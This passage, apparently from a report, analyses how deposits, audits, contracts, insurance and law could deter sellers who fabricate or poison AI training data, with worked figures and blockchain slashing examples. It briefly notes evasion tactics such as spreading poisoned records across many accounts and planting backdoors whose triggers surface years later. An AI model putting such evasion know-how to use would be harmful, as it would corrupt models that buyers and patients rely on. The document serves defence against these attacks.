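| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit if cheating saves $60,000 | Honest seller's average profit | Deposit with a $1 million outside reward | Honest seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $0 | $35.2 million | −$667,000 |
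| 10% | $650,000 | $25,000 | $13.2 million | −$225,000 |
| 20% | $233,000 | $33,000 | $5.8 million | −$78,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $37,500 | $2.1 million | −$4,000 |
| 90% | None | $38,000 | $1.1 million | $16,000 |

Deposits work well against sellers who cheat to save money, provided that the buyer catches at least a tenth of them. If the deposit has to be large enough to deter a saboteur, honest sellers lose money on average unless the detection rate is at least about 55%. Below that rate, the deposit would drive them out of the market.

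If a buyer is as likely to accuse an honest seller as a cheat, no deposit is large enough to deter cheating. The two main filters that Draganov and colleagues tested against their own attack flagged poisoned records about as often as clean ones.

### What deposits do to honest sellers

*TAO* (2025), which designs deposits for companies that run neural networks for others, adds that honest participants will join only if their reward covers their costs plus the false-accusation rate multiplied by the penalty. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) notes that weak checking raises the deposit a market needs, which makes it harder for honest participants to join.

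The barrier is highest for small sellers. One of the hospital's clinics receives $7,000 for records that cost $6,000 to collect. At the same detection rates, its deposit would be about $26,300, nearly four times its payment. The risk of a false accusation would cut its expected profit from $1,000 to about $330. If it borrowed the deposit at 10% a year and the hospital held it for six months, it would owe about $1,300 in interest and lose money on the sale. A chain of 100 clinics could post the deposits from its reserves and treat two false accusations a year as a business expense.

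Deposits add some expense to using false identities, since the operator of clinics 9 and 10 would have to post two. But the formula sets each deposit in proportion to the size of the sale, so splitting one sale between several accounts doesn't change the total deposit. Splitting can also help a saboteur, because a few poisoned records in each of 100 accounts are harder to detect than hundreds in one.

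Large deposits also encourage false accusations and bribery. A buyer that keeps forfeited deposits profits from accusing honest sellers, so the money should go to someone else. A seller about to lose its payment and a $5.8 million deposit would gain by bribing the judge with anything less than $5.9 million. *D2M* models a seller who submits poor data and bribes one of the nodes that evaluate it. It argues that both earn more by being honest, but this depends on how likely the bribe is to succeed, which the market's designer has to control.

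### A deposit that ignores unusual data

Song and colleagues found that filters could not keep cheats out of their simulated markets for model updates, so they propose "collateralized data escrow". Sellers would post a deposit that grows with the amount of data they claim to have. Audits would run separately from the trading, and a seller would forfeit its deposit if an audit found manipulation. They have not tested the scheme, which they recommend mainly for markets that anyone can join, and they concede that it may exclude poorer sellers.

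They warn against confiscating sellers' deposits merely because their updates look unusual. In their tests on small photographs, martFL, the filter that compares sellers with each other, rejected 57.7% of malicious updates and 37.5% of honest ones. At those rates, the buyer in the example above would need to require a deposit of about $197,000, and an honest seller would lose about $71,000 on average. On hospital discharge records, martFL rejected honest sellers more often than malicious ones, so any deposit would have encouraged cheating.

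Privacy noise makes this worse, because it leads martFL to reject honest sellers more often than malicious ones. Song and colleagues suggest a test that compares an update's variation with the seller's stated privacy level. This would protect a clinic that adds as much noise as it claims, but it would also give a dishonest seller a reason to claim a very strong privacy level, because the test would then allow its update to vary more.

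### Deposits in blockchain price networks

Nobody appears to run a deposit scheme of this kind for AI training data. The closest working examples are blockchain networks that collect prices. Participants post tokens that they can lose for submitting bad data, a penalty known as "slashing".

Pyth Network collects asset prices from financial companies and supplies them to blockchain applications. Its *Slashing Rulebook* defines bad data as a published price that differs by at least 2.5% from prices on the most liquid exchanges for at least 60 seconds, in normal market conditions and without Pyth having signalled unusual uncertainty. A council reviews the evidence and decides which suppliers were responsible. It can take up to 5% of the tokens staked on those suppliers, including tokens staked by outsiders, so a supplier with nothing staked on it loses no tokens.

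By the formula above, this is a weak deterrent for anyone with much to gain. To put $233,000 at risk under a 5% limit, a supplier would have to stake about $4.7 million.

Pyth began paying rewards to stakers in late 2024 from a pool of 100 million tokens, according to Pyth Network's *Pyth's Next Chapter*. *Pyth Token Phase 3*, a proposal to let the rewards end, noted that the scheme paid out about 7 million tokens a month while the network bought back only 2 to 3 million. It also proposed that members consider requiring data suppliers to stake tokens. Pyth Network's *Oracle Integrity Staking (OIS)* records that rewards stopped on 22 April 2026, although stakers could still lose tokens. Because stakers now earn nothing for that risk and can withdraw at any time, the deposit could fall to zero.

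Nibiru is a blockchain whose operators report prices. Its software penalised several of them on 5 and 7 September 2024. *Oracle Slashing*, Nibiru's incident report, concluded that they appeared to be running legitimate software without malicious intent, and that volatility in one token's price had caused the penalties. As in clinic 3's case, an automatic rule treated unusual but honest data as manipulation.

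Honest errors are common even where a penalty depends on a simple technical rule. On the Ethereum blockchain, operators lose part of their deposit for publishing conflicting or incorrect data. After about 400 had been penalised, DL News reported that software bugs and human error were more common causes than attacks. In one incident, nearly 100 of a single firm's machines lost one Ether each, almost $200,000 in total. Judging whether data is false is harder than applying Ethereum's rule. EO's *On-chain-Subjective Slashing Framework*, from another price network, points out that a blockchain's own records can't settle whether a supplier reported bad data to manipulate a price, so suppliers are more likely to lose deposits over honest mistakes.

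Ocean Protocol (2022) ran something closer to a data market. People staked its tokens in pools attached to individual datasets, mainly to support the dataset's price rather than to guarantee its quality. In the third version, large holders suddenly withdrew from the pools and hurt the other stakers, so the fourth version changed how staking worked. The token has had no staking role since 2024, according to Ocean Protocol's documentation.

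All the price networks can compare a reported price with the same asset's price on several exchanges, but the hospital has no second source for checking whether a patient was invented.

### Random audits

The detection rate *p* in the formula can come from audits. If an audit always exposes a cheat and the buyer audits one sale in five, *p* is 0.2. If audits wrongly fail one in ten of the honest sellers checked, *f* is 0.02. These values again give a deposit of $233,000.

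Auditing half of all sales would raise *p* to 0.5 and *f* to 0.05, and the deposit would fall to about $33,000. At $10,000 an audit, this would cost an extra $3,000 per sale. A seller that borrowed the deposit for six months at 10% a year would save about $10,000 in interest. But an honest seller's expected loss from false accusations would stay at about $6,700, because more frequent audits raise *p* and *f* in the same proportion. Reducing that loss requires more accurate audits. If audits wrongly condemned only one in 100 of the honest sellers audited, the loss would fall to about $600.

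Sellers must not know in advance what the buyer will check. *OVIG* handles this by having the training company first publish a commitment to its intermediate results. A random number that nobody knew beforehand then determines which stretches of the training a committee repeats. The hospital could do the same with records:

1. The clinic publishes a hash of each of its 1,000 records.
2. A public random draw picks 30 of them.
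3. The clinic has two days to produce the original scan, the appointment entry and the laboratory's invoice for each.
4. An auditor confirms some of these with the laboratory.

A clinic that fabricated all 1,000 records would have to forge papers for the 30 sampled records within two days, or for all 1,000 beforehand. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and report only the result, so the clinic need not reveal any patient's name to the hospital. If a saboteur poisoned 50 of the 1,000 records, the sample has a 79% chance of including at least one, but the papers may look genuine if the saboteur altered only the scanner code.

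*TAO* combines random audits with challenges from outsiders, who must also post a deposit. A data buyer could use this approach by rewarding tip-offs from a seller's staff, since an employee exposed the Op4G scheme.

### Holding back payment, and reputation

The formula assumes that an accused seller loses its payment. If the buyer has already paid and can't get the money back, the deposit in the example has to rise from $233,000 to $333,000. Paying after the checks therefore lowers the required deposit by $100,000, and it gives the buyer time to train a model and look for problems. But the seller then has to finance $60,000 of collection costs and trust the buyer to pay for data the buyer already has. A neutral party can hold the money until the checks are done. In *Blockchain Enabled Data Marketplace* (2018), the seller checks that the buyer has paid before releasing what the buyer needs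 to recover the data.

The delay does little against a backdoor, whose trigger may not appear for years.

A seller caught cheating can also lose future sales. *AME* (2026) calculates how this affects deposits for companies that sell computation. In its formula, the present value of the lost income reduces the required deposit, just as the payment does. In its example, a seller that expects to lose six future sales with a profit of $40,000 each needs no deposit. *AME* also states that even a low deposit is enough once the lost income exceeds a threshold, which in the example equals the $60,000 saved by cheating. Its own formula doesn't support this, because at a detection rate of 20% and without false accusations, the lost income would have to reach $200,000.

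Reputation suits sellers like Mercor, which have a few large customers and much to lose. It doesn't deter a bankrupt company such as Spirit Airlines, which can sell its emails only once and whose managers won't be in business when a buyer finds a problem. It also doesn't deter an operator with false identities, who can abandon one account and continue with another. Honest new sellers are also at a disadvantage, because they have no record to lose and would have to post the largest deposits.

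### Warranties, indemnities and insurance

Contracts can put more money at risk than a small seller could deposit. A warranty is a promise about the data, for example that every record describes a real patient, that the seller has disclosed all machine-generated text and that it has the right to sell the data. If the promise is false, the buyer can generally claim damages without proving that the seller lied. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, such as the cost of a patient's lawsuit against the hospital.

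The protection depends on the contract's liability cap, which sellers often insist on setting at the fees paid. In the example, a seller that risks only its $100,000 payment gains by cheating whenever cheating saves it more than $18,000. If the contract instead allows $500,000 in damages on top of the payment, it deters cheating as well as the $233,000 deposit does, provided that the buyer can collect the full amount from at least 47% of the cheats it catches. The buyer would collect nothing from a shell company with no assets.

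The buyer also has to prove its loss, which is difficult once it has mixed records from many suppliers. A contract can fix the damages in advance, but courts in the US and England may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the harm or to the buyer's legitimate interests. They might reject a demand for $5.8 million over a $100,000 sale. The most useful terms may therefore be those that raise the detection rate, such as a right to audit the supplier and a duty on the supplier to keep the original documents for several years.

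A small seller could buy a surety bond from an insurer instead of tying up its own cash in a deposit. If the seller defaults, the insurer pays the buyer and then recovers the money from the seller, so it has a reason to investigate the seller before issuing the bond. Ordinary insurance would remove the deterrent to fraud because the seller would not have to repay the insurer. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud.

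Akerlof's argument also applies to insurance. Sellers know more about their data than insurers do, so as premiums rise, the sellers who stay insured are those who most expect to claim. Buyers could insure themselves against bad data, but they would then have less reason to check it. Insurers also have no history of losses from which to price cover against sabotage, since no case of a paid seller planting a backdoor has become public. Zhang and colleagues list data security insurance among the open problems of data markets.

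### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the developer of a system, who is usually the buyer of the data. Article 10 requires the training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also manage how they collect data and keep track of its origin. Article 15 requires them, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

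The requirement for representative data could protect clinic 3. If a diagnostic model is meant for use in mining towns, a developer whose filter removed all the miners' records might be breaking the law.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The original Act counts medical devices among those products.

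Most large buyers of training data develop general-purpose models, which have separate rules under the EU AI Act. These developers must publish a summary of their training content and keep documentation for regulators on how they obtained the data and how they detect unsuitable sources. The Act sets no standard for how well they must detect those sources.

The EU AI Act places few direct obligations on data sellers. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services, components or processes, so that the developer gets the information it needs. The list does not mention datasets, so it is unclear whether a data seller has to sign an agreement. The Act's main effect on sellers will probably be indirect, because buyers facing fines will have more reason to demand warranties and audits.

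### What fraud law has reached

Fraud law applies to sellers without any AI rule. American prosecutors used the wire fraud statute against the managers of Op4G and Slice. The statute covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic communications. The maximum penalty includes prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gross gain or loss, whichever is greater, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire. Courts have also punished the founder of Frank for a fabricated customer list. Neither case involved AI training data, but a seller that invented patients for the hospital would be committing much the same deception.

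Criminal law has two advantages over deposits. Prison deters people who have no money to forfeit, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which keeps false accusations rare but also lowers the detection rate. Honest buyers of survey data could not tell real answers from invented ones, and a prosecutor without an insider's emails would have the same difficulty. Workers in other countries, like many of Op4G's "ants", are also harder to prosecute.

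The law is less clear when a seller sabotages a dataset but delivers mostly genuine records. If the seller promised clean data and took payment, it may have committed fraud as well as breached its contract. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also forbids knowingly transmitting information to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that this covers poisoned records, but no court appears to have ruled on this. The seller could reply that the buyer chose to train on the records.
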